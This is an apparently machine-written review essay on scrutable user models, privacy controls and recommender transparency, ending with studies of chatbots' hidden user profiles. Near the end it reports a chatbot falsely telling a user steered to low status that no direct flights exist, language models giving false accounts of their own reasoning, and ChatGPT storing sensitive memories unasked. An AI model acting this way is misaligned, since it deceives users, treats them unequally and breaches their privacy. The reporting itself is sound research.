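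Long and Aleven later tested a redesigned set of skill bars in two classroom experiments on solving equations, with 302 seventh- and eighth-grade pupils. The new version was designed to help pupils assess their own skills. The experiments also varied whether pupils shared control with the program over which problem to do next, so Long and Aleven could separate the effects of the two features.

In the first and smaller experiment, pupils with the open model learned more, and sharing control made no difference. In the larger one, the open model had no overall effect, but among pupils who shared control over the choice of problems, those with the open model learned significantly more than those without it. Both experiments show that an open model with self-assessment can improve learning, but their results differ on whether it is enough by itself. The larger experiment fits the SQL-Tutor results,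 and a reasonable guess from the two is that students benefit from seeing the model when they have a choice to make. Neither the smaller nor the larger experiment shows that a display without self-assessment would have worked.

### Comparison with classmates

A student who knows only that they have mastered 60 per cent of a course cannot tell whether that is good. Somyürek and colleagues studied the effect of also showing students how others are doing. Students at the University of Pittsburgh used a practice system called Mastery Grids, in which each topic is a square that gets greener as they progress. Half of an undergraduate Java class and part of a master's-level database class saw only their own squares. The others also saw the class average and an anonymous list of their classmates, with their own position marked.

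Before and after an eight-week period, students took a test, predicted which questions they could solve, and estimated what percentage of the class would score below them.

| Course and display | Before: actual rank | Before: estimate | After: actual rank | After: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, own progress only | 39 | 71 | 57 | 72 |
| Java, with classmates | 35 | 77 | 55 | 66 |
| Databases, own progress only | 51 | 39 | 52 | 76 |
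| Databases, with classmates | 47 | 30 | 61 | 59 |

By the end, students who saw only their own progress overestimated their rank on both courses. Among those who saw their classmates, the average estimate no longer differed significantly from the average actual rank. But averages can hide individual errors. Estimates in the database group varied widely, so some of those students may have been far too optimistic and others far too pessimistic. An accurate estimate also doesn't necessarily show reflection, because a student who has seen their position in a list can repeat it without thinking about it.

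Seeing classmates' progress made no difference to how well students predicted their own answers. On the Java course, the average KMA rose to 0.59 in both groups, from 0.21 among students who saw only their own progress and 0.13 among the others. On the database course, it hardly changed. Every student had some form of open model, so the study cannot show that the model caused the improvement in Java. Eight weeks of learning the language could have caused it, especially as students who scored higher on the final test also judged themselves more accurately. The analysis also left out students who had barely used the system, including about half of those who had logged in on the database course.

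### Asking people to explain themselves

The most direct evidence for prompting comes from experiments that add questions. In the Fitbit experiment, some participants answered six questions before they saw or made their two-week exercise plan, including why they wanted to walk more and then why that was important to them. The researchers took the repeated "why" from interviews with people such as personal trainers. One trainer said that clients usually start with a generic goal, such as losing ten pounds, and only later explain that they want to fit into their old jeans or get over a break-up. Participants' answers changed in a similar way. One who wanted more exercise went on to write about keeping up with an active son and making him proud.

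Sixty-two people set up plans, and the analysis of their walking covers the 40 who continued to the end.

| Who made the plan | Questions first? | People | Daily steps before | Daily steps during | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The participant | Yes | 11 | 10,589 | 12,543 | +1,954 |
| The website | Yes | 11 | 8,666 | 11,564 | +2,898 |
| The participant | No | 11 | 9,733 | 10,420 | +687 |
| The website | No | 7 | 7,652 | 8,556 | +904 |

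*Personalization revisited* reports that people who answered the questions walked an average of 2,425 more steps than they had before. The other groups also walked slightly more, although their increases were not statistically significant, so the advantage over them is nearer 1,650 steps. The paper reports that one pair of groups improved significantly and the other did not, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the pairs. More than a third of the people who made plans had dropped out by then, including nine of the 16 who got the website's plan without any questions.

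It is also unclear how much of the effect came from reflection. After the two "why" questions, the website asked practical planning questions about easy ways to start, likely obstacles, how to deal with them, and how many minutes of walking would fit into a normal day. It also kept everyone's answers beside their progress, where they could serve as reminders. People who answered the questions enjoyed following their plans less, rating the experience 4.7 out of 7 compared with 5.5 for the others. They may have been working harder, but a company that judges its app by customer satisfaction might remove the questions because of the lower ratings.

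In 2024, Harsh Kumar and colleagues reported two randomised experiments in university computer science courses. In the first, with 145 students, those who had a guided conversation with a language model about what they had learned from an assignment did better on an exam two weeks later than those who did not. In the second, with 112 students, those who reflected with the language model did about as well as those who filled in a reflection questionnaire, and both groups did better than those who only reviewed lecture slides. So the conversation may have mattered less than having to answer questions at all. Neither experiment tested whether students also benefit from seeing a model of themselves.

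### When people believe the inference

Some experiments suggest that people may simply adopt an inference about themselves, whereas prompts and displays both rely on people thinking about it before they accept it. In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Reczek studied advertisements that companies choose based on a person's browsing. People who knew why they were seeing such an advertisement treated it as a description of themselves. An advertisement for an environmentally friendly product, for example, could make them see themselves as greener and become more interested in buying the product. The effect depended on the description having some connection to how they had behaved.

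Descriptions of people's feelings can have a similar influence. In *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Victoria Hollis and colleagues showed people readings from a sensor that measures how well the skin conducts electricity, which changes with arousal. They presented the same measure either as a sign of something positive, such as alertness, or as a sign of stress, and this affected how participants judged their own emotions.

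*Reading news with a purpose* (Sullivan, Bountouridis and colleagues, 2019) tested an interface that explained the profiles a news service had built from people's reading. The interface also gave readers a goal, either to broaden their horizons or to discover the unexplored, and the choice of goal influenced which recommended stories they intended to read. The goal may have prompted readers to reflect, or they may just have followed a suggestion. The study measured intentions, so it does not show whether their reading changed.

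These results weaken the claim that a model can be useful for reflection even if it is wrong. The claim is reasonable for Mr Collins, because the learner can argue against a mistaken estimate and the program asks for reasons. It is much less convincing for a profile that people read once and believe. If Jane reads in her Mynews profile that she has little interest in economic policy, she may skip the next story about unemployment because she now thinks of herself as someone who doesn't read such things. Mynews would then record the skipped story as further evidence for its estimate.

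### When a display is enough

A display seems most likely to prompt useful thought by itself when it shows people a specific difference that they can check. Notice, a program for adult language learners, highlighted their use of irregular plurals and past tenses beside a native speaker's. Learners noticed the forms at once and a week later still remembered many of them, without any teaching in between. Bull and Kay acknowledge that some learners might have looked the forms up during the week, but prompting them to do that was one of the program's aims. A bar labelled with the name of an algebra skill gives a pupil much less specific information to check.

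Prompting matters more when people trust the display, have no decision to make, or need to think about their aims. Simprac, which trains medical students on simulated patients with chronic illnesses, does it well by asking students after each consultation to rate how important each of their questions and tests was. It also shows them how their performance compares with that of a relevant group, such as other medical students. Asking for the rating before showing the comparison, as Long and Aleven recommended for skill bars, would prevent students from just copying the program's assessment.

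Prompts do not always work without a model, though. In an experiment by Ivon Arroyo and colleagues that Long and Aleven describe, pupils learned more when a tutor gave them both study tips and simple statistics about their recent performance. The tips alone had no effect. Students also tire of answering. One student using ordinary skill bars in the OLMlets study admitted to clicking "very sure" most of the time, and another stopped paying attention to the confidence question after the first few attempts. A program that asks after every exercise may therefore prompt less thought than one that asks occasionally, when users are about to choose what to do next.

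## The case against relying on individual controls

Scrutable models, appeals and reflective displays all require people to do something, such as read a profile, point out a mistake or answer a question about themselves. Sceptics accept that this can help someone in a particular case, but doubt that it can control large numbers of automated systems. They have several separate reasons, so answering one may not answer the others.

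### What control costs

*Adaptive Interfaces and Agents* (Jameson, 2008) describes a trade-off between controllability and obtrusiveness. Controllability is the extent to which users can bring about or prevent particular actions or states of a system when they want to. Obtrusiveness is the extent to which a system takes attention that users need for their main task. Designers often provide control by having the system ask permission before it does anything important, but every request interrupts the user. If Mynews asked Jane to approve each change to her interests, she would have close control over the model but less time to read the news.

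Even people who pay attention to a setting may not know what to choose. Jameson's example is the delay before a key starts repeating when someone holds it down. People with some physical impairments need a longer delay, but they may not know which delay suits them, and the best one can change from day to day. Software from IBM therefore inferred a suitable delay from their typing.

Jameson and Schwarzkopf (2002), in *Pros and Cons of Controllability*, tested how much control people wanted over event recommendations on a conference website. Each of 18 participants tried a version that updated its recommendations automatically, one that let the user decide when to update them, and one that did not adapt. Participants' responses differed markedly, for reasons ranging from stable differences between people to unpredictable features of the situation.

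A follow-up suggests that some participants wanted control because of a flaw in the automatic version. In the 2005 talk *User Modeling Meets Usability Goals*, Jameson explained that controlled updating let people follow up several recommendations from one list before it changed. The researchers redesigned the interface so that people could also do this with automatic updating, and tested it with 28 students. Preferences generally shifted towards automatic updating, although large differences remained. The two experiments were separate, so differences between their participants may explain part of the shift.

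Jameson also described a guide that directed people around a shopping mall while they tried to buy six kinds of item in 20 minutes. Five people used a version that explained its directions. Most of them felt too rushed to read the explanations and preferred to just follow the directions.

The usual reply is that better design can reduce the burden on users. At first, the office system that learned when to turn on the fan either acted by itself or interrupted the occupant with a dialog box, and many users disliked the result either way. The designers then added a small separate screen where the system could make a suggestion that the occupant was free to ignore, or announce that it would act in a few seconds unless the occupant cancelled. Jameson reports that this significantly improved acceptance, and describes the approach as expanding the design space.

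People will also do some work for control if they value the result. Jameson describes a field study in which most experienced Microsoft Word users, after several weeks with menus they could customise themselves, preferred these to menus that adapted automatically. But each of these studies involved a single program. A small screen that works well in one office would be much less welcome if every service Jane used had one.

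### Who has to do the work

Daniel Solove, a law professor, calls the legal version of this approach "privacy self-management". The law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the harms and benefits of each use. *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (Solove, 2013) argues that too many organisations hold people's data for anyone to manage it separately with each one. Many harms also come from pieces of data that different organisations combine over time, so people cannot judge the risk when they hand over one piece.

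Solove's *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* goes further and describes rights as unpaid chores. It cites an estimate by Aleecia McDonald and Lorrie Cranor that reading every relevant privacy notice would take a person more than 200 hours a year, before they had corrected or deleted anything. People who don't do these chores may get the blame, because some commentators treat unused rights as evidence that nobody cares about privacy.

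One of Solove's examples closely resembles Jane's unpaid phone bill. The American credit bureau TransUnion offered a service that checked people's names against a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other criminals. The service compared only first and last names, and it wrongly marked more than 8,000 people as a "potential match" on their credit reports. One of them, Ramirez, found out from a car salesperson. Many of the others didn't know they had been flagged, so they couldn't use their right to correct the record. Comparing dates of birth as well would probably have prevented most of the errors without anyone having to complain.

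Solove also explains why a credit bureau might not bother to prevent errors. An error can lose someone a loan or a job, but it does the bureau little harm, since the lender will probably never notice it. Relying on corrections leaves the work to the people the errors harm, while the company that could prevent them cheaply has little reason to do so.

In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make a related argument about transparency, listing ten limitations of the idea that people can govern a system by seeing inside it. One is that individuals must find the information, interpret it and decide how much it matters. Another is that exposure achieves little against an organisation that can withstand the embarrassment. A system that keeps learning may also have changed by the time anyone understands it. They would examine how the software, the institutions and the people around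 it work together, instead of concentrating on the code or data.

Supporters of individual rights can reply that this is a reason to give organisations more duties, not to give people fewer controls. Solove largely agrees, saying that rights belong in privacy law and that answering requests makes organisations find out what data they hold. Regulators also learn about many violations from individual complaints. The difficulty is political, because a government or company can cite its controls as a reason to do nothing else, as some governments have done with their appeals processes.

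### Harms that no single profile shows

Suppose 1,000 nurses on short contracts and 1,000 in permanent jobs apply to Jane's bank, and 800 in each group would repay their loans. Among those who would repay, the bank refuses 240 nurses on short contracts (30 per cent) but only 80 in permanent jobs (10 per cent). The bank correctly explains to Jane that moving house lowered her score. She would get the same explanation if the bank treated both groups equally well, so she cannot discover the gap from it.

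Individual appeals would hardly reduce the gap either. If 24 of the 240 appealed and won, the bank would still have refused 216 of the 800, or 27 per cent.

Jane couldn't remove the inference about her moves by deleting her own past records, because the model learned about frequent movers from other customers. Solove calls such data "interrelated" and illustrates the problem with the board game Clue. A company that records every other suspect as innocent has in effect recorded that Colonel Mustard is guilty, even if it deletes his file. To protect him, it would have to change the other suspects' records too, and they might reasonably object. A successful request to see or delete a record also usually affects only the person who made it, whereas a successful free speech challenge to a law can change the law for everyone.

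Supporters of contestability can answer that people don't have to complain alone. Complaints from Uber drivers led to an investigation of the company's whole system, and a class action over Australia's robodebt scheme ended in a settlement that paid compensation. The law can therefore deal with a pattern, but this depends heavily on somebody bringing the individual cases together, and each person may need access to their own records before they can contribute.

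### Inferences a system should not keep

The remaining objection applies even when a profile is accurate, nobody is treated unfairly and the controls are easy to use. If an AI assistant correctly infers that Jane is looking for another job, she has no error to correct. She objects to the assistant drawing or storing that conclusion at all.

Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget*, asked 146 people about things they had told an AI assistant and later wanted it to forget. They derived 15 categories from 179 incidents. Some, such as health and finances, already appear in privacy laws, while others, such as loneliness or a low opinion of oneself, are less familiar as legal categories. Context also mattered, since someone might be happy for an assistant to remember that they work in technology but not that they are looking for a new job while still employed.

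Existing controls fit these wishes badly. People can turn memory off, but then they lose the parts they find useful. A temporary chat helps only if they know in advance that they will say something sensitive. Otherwise, they have to find and delete what the assistant has stored. Xu and colleagues object that this relies on users to repair memory "one memory at a time".

Their alternative, Fence, applies a rule before anything enters memory. It starts with all 15 categories protected, and users can deselect any they want the assistant to remember. A language model checks each message, and if it finds a protected subject, the assistant still helps but keeps the whole conversation out of its memory. The conversation also disappears after 24 hours unless the user chooses otherwise.

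Fifteen people tried the same task with Fence and with ordinary memory controls. They found Fence easier to use and trusted it more, and their median rating of how well they understood the memory's behaviour was 4.5 with Fence, compared with 3.5 with the ordinary controls. Median mental effort was 3 with Fence and 4 without it on a nine-point scale, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants still had to choose categories and decide when to make exceptions. The sessions lasted about an hour, too short to measure the main expected saving in effort, which is avoiding months of memory clean-up.

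Fence also shows why a limit on memory is hard to enforce. In a test on 1,300 messages, its language model found 82 per cent of the researchers' category labels, and about a third of the labels it assigned were wrong. A missed message can still enter memory, and a false alarm removes something the user may have wanted to keep. The software also has to infer that Jane is looking for a job before it can keep that fact out of memory. Fence therefore limits what the assistant stores, and a strict ban on inference would need a different design.

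People also disagree about where the limits should be. One participant let the assistant remember their profession to avoid explaining it again. Another said a novelist might want it to remember a character's traumatic past. This is a small version of what Solove calls the consent dilemma, in which people's consent is often not meaningful, but overruling it to protect them takes away their choice. In *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation*, Schneier (2024) quotes Solove's later compromise, which is that consent should give organisations less power and impose duties on those that rely on it.

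### Defaults, limits, audits and collective action

Sceptics propose several measures that do not depend on each person looking after their own profile. Jane's credit file shows how they differ.

| Measure | What it could mean for Jane | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Protective default | The bureau ignores a debt unless both the name and date of birth match hers | Somebody setting the default in her interest |
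| Limit on inference | The bureau may not use house moves to predict repayment | Checks that the model doesn't use a substitute, such as the number of past addresses |
| Outside audit | An independent examiner looks for false debts and compares refusals across occupations | Access to the files, the model and its results |
| Collective complaint | A nurses' union challenges the scoring of all its members | Members sharing their records, and an authority that accepts joint complaints |
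| Representative | A consumer group takes part in redesigning the score | Knowledge of what different applicants need, and some power over the design |

The default would have helped everyone in Jane's position with the phone bill, including those who never looked at their files. It would not help with her moves. A limit on inference would, but it might make the forecasts less accurate, and lenders could respond by charging everyone slightly more. A legal right to reasonable inferences would at least require the bureau to defend its choice.

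Solove favours outside audits of accuracy in industries such as credit reporting. These audits work better for checking the phone bill than for assessing the gap between the two groups of nurses. An auditor can check whether a debt belongs to Jane, but can only estimate how many refused applicants would have repaid, because they were never lent the money.

Advocates of scrutable models reply that none of these measures works if nobody can see and understand the model. *Transparent to whom* argues that algorithms cannot be held accountable without "a critical audience". Kay's method of keeping the evidence for each conclusion would help an auditor as much as it helps Jane, since both could trace a score back to its sources. Individuals also know things that auditors don't. An audit could confirm that Jane bought four musicals but miss that they were presents for her father.

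That reply is a convincing argument for keeping models readable, but it does not prove that every person needs a control panel. A bureau could give auditors confidential access and show Jane nothing. Her own access matters most when she knows something the file is missing, or when she has a right to see the file whether or not this improves the results.

Evidence can settle how many errors each approach finds and what its drawbacks are. Americans have had legal rights to see and correct their credit reports since the 1970s, but Solove cites a 2013 government report that about 5 per cent of consumers had an error serious enough to raise their borrowing costs. This shows that the rights were not enough, but not how many errors they had already removed or whether audits would have done better. Researchers could test this by having auditors examine a random sample of files in full, then checking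 how many of the errors had already been reported by the people concerned. They could also measure whether a default such as Fence's saves effort over a year, and how much useful personalisation it loses.

The results would not show whether an assistant should be allowed to remember a correct inference that Jane is looking for a job. If audits and individuals found the same errors, the results would also not show who should do the checking, since audits would cost the bureau money and Jane would have to spend her own time checking her file.

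## Is the model people are shown the one the system uses?

Keeping a model readable, for auditors or for Jane, is useful only if the readable version affects what the system does. In Kay's early programs there was little doubt that it did, because the learner could open the same component the program used and see the evidence accumulated there. Many recommender systems now have nothing comparable to inspect. They represent each person as an embedding, a list of numbers that the system adjusts until its predictions fit the person's past behaviour.

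One common method, matrix factorisation, also gives every film a list of numbers and combines the two lists to predict a rating. If the lists had only two numbers each, Jane's might be (0.8, −0.3) and a Flipper film's (0.9, 0.1). The prediction would be 0.8 × 0.9 + (−0.3) × 0.1 = 0.69, on a scale from −1 for dislike to 1 for liking. Nobody chose what the first number stands for, and there may be no word for it. Real lists are much longer. Even if the service showed Jane her whole list, she could not check it or sensibly change it.

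Designers who want a readable page often add a description separate from the model the system uses. *Transparent, Scrutable and Explainable User Models for Personalized Recommendation* (Balog, Radlinski and Arakelyan, 2019) distinguishes transparency, an honest account of how a system selects its recommendations, from justification, a plausible description that may have no connection to the algorithm. A page telling Jane that she likes films about animals could be either, and she couldn't tell which by reading it.

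Answering this requires changing the data the system holds about a person and observing the results. Let s be what the page shows, h everything else the system holds about the person, and i an item such as a film. The system gives the item a score f(s, h, i). Edits work if changing s reorders the items in the way the person asked for. Hidden data has no effect if changing h while keeping s the same makes no difference, so that two people with identical pages get identical recommendations. A system can meet either condition without meeting the other.

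### Five sentences about films

Balog and colleagues built a film recommender that could describe a person's tastes in a few sentences. It starts from ratings and from tags, short labels such as "science fiction" that users attach to films. A tag's weight is the person's average rating for films with that tag. Pairs of tags allow for exceptions. If Jane rates eight science fiction films, giving −1 to five of them and 1 to the three about space exploration, her weight for science fiction is (−5 + 3) / 8 = −0.25. Her average for the three space films is 1, so the pair's weight is the difference, 1 − (−0.25) = 1.25. The program can then write that she doesn't like science fiction unless it is about space exploration.

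The program ranks such statements by how strong the preference is, how statistically reliable it is and how many of the person's ratings it covers, and shows the top five. The researchers compared a "fully" transparent version, which used only those five statements, with a "partially" transparent one, which showed five but used every statement it had generated. In a study with 122 people, they scored the recommendations from 0 to 1, with higher scores when films people like appeared near the top of the list.

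| Statements the recommender uses | Score without film popularity | Score with film popularity |
|---|---|---|
| Only the five on the page | 0.499 | 0.643 |
| All of them, with five on the page | 0.648 | 0.670 |

When the system also considered each film's overall popularity, leaving out the statements people couldn't see lowered its score very little. But recommending the most popular films to everybody scored 0.628, so popularity accounted for most of the score. Without popularity, leaving out the hidden statements lowered the score by almost a quarter. Showing and using 15 statements instead of five recovered much of that loss, but gave people three times as much to check.

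The five statements were often wrong. People accepted 57 per cent of the statements about a single tag and 34 per cent of those about a pair of tags, even when they could reject the example film and keep the rest. Some may have objected to the tag itself, since users attach tags inconsistently.

Radlinski, Balog and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Natural Language User Profiles for Transparent and Scrutable Recommendation* that even the fully transparent version of the earlier recommender relied on tag weights that its text did not contain. Someone who hates most science fiction, with a weight of −0.9, could read the same sentence as Jane and get different films.

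### A text profile as the only input

Radlinski and colleagues proposed removing the hidden part altogether. The user model would be a natural-language profile, a short text written by the system that a person could read and freely edit. The system would base its recommendations on that text alone. In one of their invented examples, a system infers from someone's ratings that they like beer events, and the person rewrites this to say that they make their own beer and so enjoy microbreweries. People could also describe tastes they would like to have, which their past behaviour cannot show, or copy the profile to another service.

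The profile has to be short enough to check, so it cannot list every film Jane has seen, and a service that avoids repeats needs a second record. Radlinski and colleagues suggest that such a record might serve only to filter out repeats, but it would still affect the results without appearing in the profile. Words are also ambiguous, and the software may not apply "funny" in the sense Jane intends.

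In their own small trial, they gave LaMDA, a large language model, three worked examples and then short descriptions, each of a single taste. For funny films about space exploration, it suggested *Spaceballs* and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, which fit well. But it also recommended *Se7en* as a film that reveals the killer from the beginning, which *Se7en* does not do.

Ramos, Rahmani and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations Using Natural Language User Profiles*, built a complete system of this kind from Amazon and TripAdvisor reviews. Their software picks out a key word from each review, such as "pool" from praise for a hotel's swimming pool. It averages the person's ratings for each word and selects the five most important words, based on how strong the person's opinion is, how often the word comes up and how reliable the average is. A language model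 then reads five reviews for each word and writes a profile of at most 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words.

A second, smaller language model takes the profile and the name of a film or hotel and predicts the person's rating from 1 to 5. The researchers trained it on ratings people had given. It receives no user ID or user embedding, so two people with the same profile get the same predictions.

Predictions from the text profiles were nearly as accurate as those from matrix factorisation. On Amazon's films, the error, measured in stars with large mistakes weighted more heavily, was 0.944 for the text profiles and 0.925 for matrix factorisation. On TripAdvisor's hotels, it was 0.804 and 0.786 respectively. That is impressive, given that the average Amazon user in the data had about 60 reviews and each profile was a single paragraph. Five master's students checked a sample of profiles and found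 about nine in ten relevant to the person's reviews, though many were too long or repetitive.

Ramos and colleagues also report several limits. The average rating in both collections was about four stars, so most profiles contained only likes. The system therefore had few dislikes to learn from, which made it difficult to add a dislike to a profile. The language model sometimes named actors the reviews had not mentioned, which could introduce errors, and it was much slower than an ordinary recommender.

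To test whether edits worked, the researchers had another language model add a new preference to 200 profiles that did not mention it. The system then ranked 100 items that matched the preference and 100 that did not. For every preference they tried, more matching items appeared in the top ten. No real users edited their profiles, but on this evidence the system seemed to meet both conditions.

### Edits that raise every rating

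In *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, Mamie and van den Bergh (September 2026) repeated the work with openly available models and obtained almost the same accuracy, with errors of 0.952 for films and 0.809 for hotels. They then looked more closely at what happened when a profile changed.

Researchers wrote a profile for someone who likes romantic comedies and had the system rate 110 films from each of three genres. They then replaced it with a profile for someone whose favourite genre is crime and mystery, and had the system rate 110 films from each genre again.

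| Films | Average rating with the romance profile | Average rating with the crime profile | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | 4.096 | 4.155 | +0.059 |
| Action | 4.008 | 4.074 | +0.066 |
| Crime | 3.999 | 4.085 | +0.086 |

The new profile raised the ratings of all three genres, and the differences between the increases were not statistically significant. Romance still had the highest average. The share of crime films in the top 50 rose only from 28 to 30 per cent.

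The system behaved roughly as if a rating were the sum of two separate numbers, one for the person and one for the film. A profile that adds 0.1 to every film's rating doesn't change the order of the films. Mamie and van den Bergh measured how closely the system followed this pattern by pairing 25 real profiles with 24 films. The choice of profile accounted for 48.5 per cent of the variation in ratings and the choice of film for 35.5 per cent. Only 16.1 per cent came from the combination of the two, which would include any effect of matching films to a person's tastes. When the system saw film titles without descriptions, this share fell to 4.1 per cent.

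They also bypassed the text and altered the numbers inside the model that represented the profile. This raised a separate classifier's estimate, based on those numbers, of the probability that the person preferred crime films from 6 per cent to almost 100. But the average position of crime films in the list of 330 moved by at most 0.2 places. The two tastes could therefore be told apart from the model's internal state, but that difference had almost no effect on its recommendations.

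Good accuracy figures had concealed the problem because both papers tested the system only on rating and ordering films that the person had already chosen to watch and review. The training data were limited in the same way. If they contain only films Jane picked for herself, they have no examples of how she reacts to a film that doesn't suit her, and the model can do well by learning that she rates generously and that some films are better than others.

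In a harder test, one film that each of 200 users had liked was hidden among 99 they had never reviewed. A matrix factorisation method trained to rank items placed the liked film ahead of about 81 per cent of the others on average, compared with 70 per cent for ranking by popularity alone. The text-profile system scored 51 per cent with descriptions, which is no better than chance, and 54 per cent with titles alone. Matrix factorisation trained to predict ratings did almost as badly, at 55 per cent, which suggests that the problem is the training goal rather than the use of text. Training the text-profile system to rank might improve its results, but Mamie and van den Bergh did not try this.

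Mamie and van den Bergh made different edits from Ramos and colleagues, who changed 200 real profiles and tested other preferences, so the two papers do not fully contradict each other. However, the test with 200 users also used real profiles, and a system that cannot find a film someone liked has captured little of that person's taste for an edit to change. Mamie and van den Bergh's conclusion still describes the profiles as a way for users to steer predictions. They are more candid in their analysis, where they write that users get "control over how generously they are modeled rather than what they are recommended".

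This result complicates the case for making the readable text the only input. No hidden information about the person could affect the predictions, but the text itself hardly affected which films ranked highest.

### Following one edit through Instagram

A company is unlikely to replace a large recommender with a paragraph of text, but it can connect the recommender to a readable list of interests. Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe in *CLEAR* how Meta has done this on Instagram and Facebook. They work for Meta and are testing its product, but several of their tests are large randomised experiments on real users.

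The system infers interests from a person's recent activity, checks each one against what the person watched or did, and lists some of them on a page where the person can add or remove entries. Suppose Jane adds "painting", although she has never watched a video about it. The system standardises her wording and checks the entry against the same content rules it applies to inferred interests. It stores the entry separately from its own inferences, so a later inference cannot overwrite it.

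In the next stage, candidate selection, the recommender gathers a pool of videos to rank. Little in Jane's history would lead the recommender to include painting videos, so CLEAR searches for her words and rewritten versions of them, and looks for videos whose embeddings are close to that of the new interest. If she had watched painting videos before, it would also look for similar ones. A filter removes off-topic candidates.

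The painting videos then compete with others chosen to match years of Jane's behaviour. CLEAR gives them a temporary bonus in the ranking and can reserve a few of the top positions for them. During delivery, it counts the painting videos she has seen recently, including those the ordinary recommender found by itself. If she has seen many, it promotes the subject less, and if she has seen few, it searches again. The ordinary recommender learns from her reactions as usual.

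The average user who added interests got at least one matching video later the same day for 79.6 per cent of those interests. Some of those videos would have appeared anyway, so to measure the edit's effect, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions of Instagram with progressively more of these mechanisms switched off.

| Mechanism, in the order removed | Fall in new interests matched the same day |
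|---|---|
| Ranking bonus | 8.7 percentage points |
| Reserved top positions | 11.1 points |
| Dedicated search for candidates | 13.7 points |
| All of them | 33.5 points |

The edit therefore had a substantial effect, and a system that only reordered the existing candidates would have lost much of it. A different order of removal might divide the 33.5 points differently. One matching video in a day is also a modest standard, though an independent AI judge classified 87 per cent of the videos shown for a declared interest as on topic.

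Removing an interest was less reliable. The system already filtered out subjects that people had asked not to see, but some kept returning through ordinary recommendations. When Guo and colleagues also demoted similar videos, the share of unwanted subjects that reappeared fell by 11.8 per cent on the same day and 24 per cent after 28 days. These are relative reductions, so some unwanted subjects still appeared.

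CLEAR does much worse on hidden information. The page shows only some of the interests in use, and Guo and colleagues say they do not expose everything the recommender has learned. The older embedding system still runs underneath. In one test, the interests CLEAR retained matched only 54 per cent of the events in people's histories, but the ordinary recommender could also learn from the rest, so two people with identical pages could get very different videos.

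Users can't tell from a page's accuracy whether it shows the model the system uses, because a page can become more accurate by leaving things out. In one review, 393 users rated about 88.5 per cent of 7,261 displayed interests as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one was that they had watched something without being interested in it. When the researchers required three supporting events for each inferred interest, the share of retained interests that matched a reference profile rose from 69.9 to 77.4 per cent, but the share of the reference profile that the system captured fell from 46.2 to 28.7 per cent. Jane can be fairly confident that adding "painting" will do something, but she can't conclude that Instagram hasn't inferred her interest in new jobs just because the page doesn't mention it.

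### A chatbot's picture of its user

A chatbot may treat people differently without storing any profile of them, by picking up clues from the conversation and adjusting its answers. Asking it to explain itself is unreliable, because language models often give convincing but false accounts of their own reasoning. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, looked inside the model for its representation of the user.

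They used Llama 2, a language model whose internal numbers researchers can inspect, and concentrated on the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They needed conversations with people whose characteristics they knew, and had language models invent about 13,900 of them by playing users of different kinds. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal state. If x is the list of 5,120 numbers at one layer of the model and θ a list of weights, a probe calculates

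p = σ(x · θ),

where σ converts the result to a probability between 0 and 1. To get a reading, the researchers added an unfinished statement about the user's age, for example, after the last message and applied the probe at the point where the model would complete it. On invented conversations held back from training, the best probes were right between 94 and 98 per cent of the time.

A probe can be accurate even if the model never uses the information it reads, as with the film recommender that could represent a taste for crime without using it. Chen and colleagues therefore tested whether changing the model's internal state, x, changed its answers. They replaced x with x + Nv, where v is a direction associated with, say, high socioeconomic status and N sets the size of the change. For each user characteristic, they asked the model 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, shifting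 the state in opposite directions. Another language model correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions.

In one particularly worrying case, a user asked about travelling to Hawaii, and the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said that no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that the chatbot's model of them had affected it.

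The dashboard, TalkTuner, displays the four characteristics beside the conversation, each with a confidence percentage. They start as "unknown" and change as the person types. The user can click an arrow to set a characteristic, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer. People can compare the two answers to test whether the displayed characteristic affects what the chatbot writes.

However, the display and the control use slightly different measurements. The probes that were best at reading a characteristic were worse at changing it, succeeding for 80 to 93 per cent of the questions, so the researchers trained a second set for the controls. Moving a bar therefore does not directly edit the number behind it. The experiment also shows that a strong push in a given direction can change an answer, but not how much that direction affects ordinary conversations.

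The invented conversations are another weakness. The researchers instructed the language model to make each one reflect the user's gender or other characteristic, which invites stereotypes. They had to drop a non-binary category partly because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation. A high score on such material doesn't guarantee an accurate reading of a real person. The dashboard's four bars also leave out anything else the model may infer, such as the user's politics or state of mind. Chen and colleagues called the dashboard early and imprecise, and compared it to the first fuel gauges in cars, which swung about as the car moved but could still show whether there was any petrol left.

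Building such a display requires access to the language model's internal numbers. Outside researchers have that access for models they can download, but for most commercial chatbots only the company could provide the display.

### What ChatGPT saves

Chatbots with a memory feature keep a written record. ChatGPT's consists of short notes that users can review, change and delete. These notes are similar in form to the natural-language profile that Radlinski and colleagues described, but the chatbot also uses other sources of information.

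*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how the notes came about. Eighty people, mostly in Europe and the United States, used their legal right of access to get their data from OpenAI and donated it to the researchers. Sixty-five of them had saved memories, 2,050 in all. Only 84 of these (4 per cent) followed an explicit request to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the rest without being asked. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save", so they may have missed a few phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

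OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not save sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues found that 28 per cent of the memories contained personal data as European law defines it, such as names or details of someone's economic situation. Seven per cent contained data in the law's specially protected categories, most often about health, and just over half of the participants had at least one such memory. A language model classified the memories and agreed with human checkers only 74 per cent of the time, so these percentages are approximate.

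Fifty-two per cent of the memories recorded something about the person's state of mind, mostly wishes and goals, but also fears, feelings and beliefs. One recorded that the user was afraid of failure, especially when making major career decisions.

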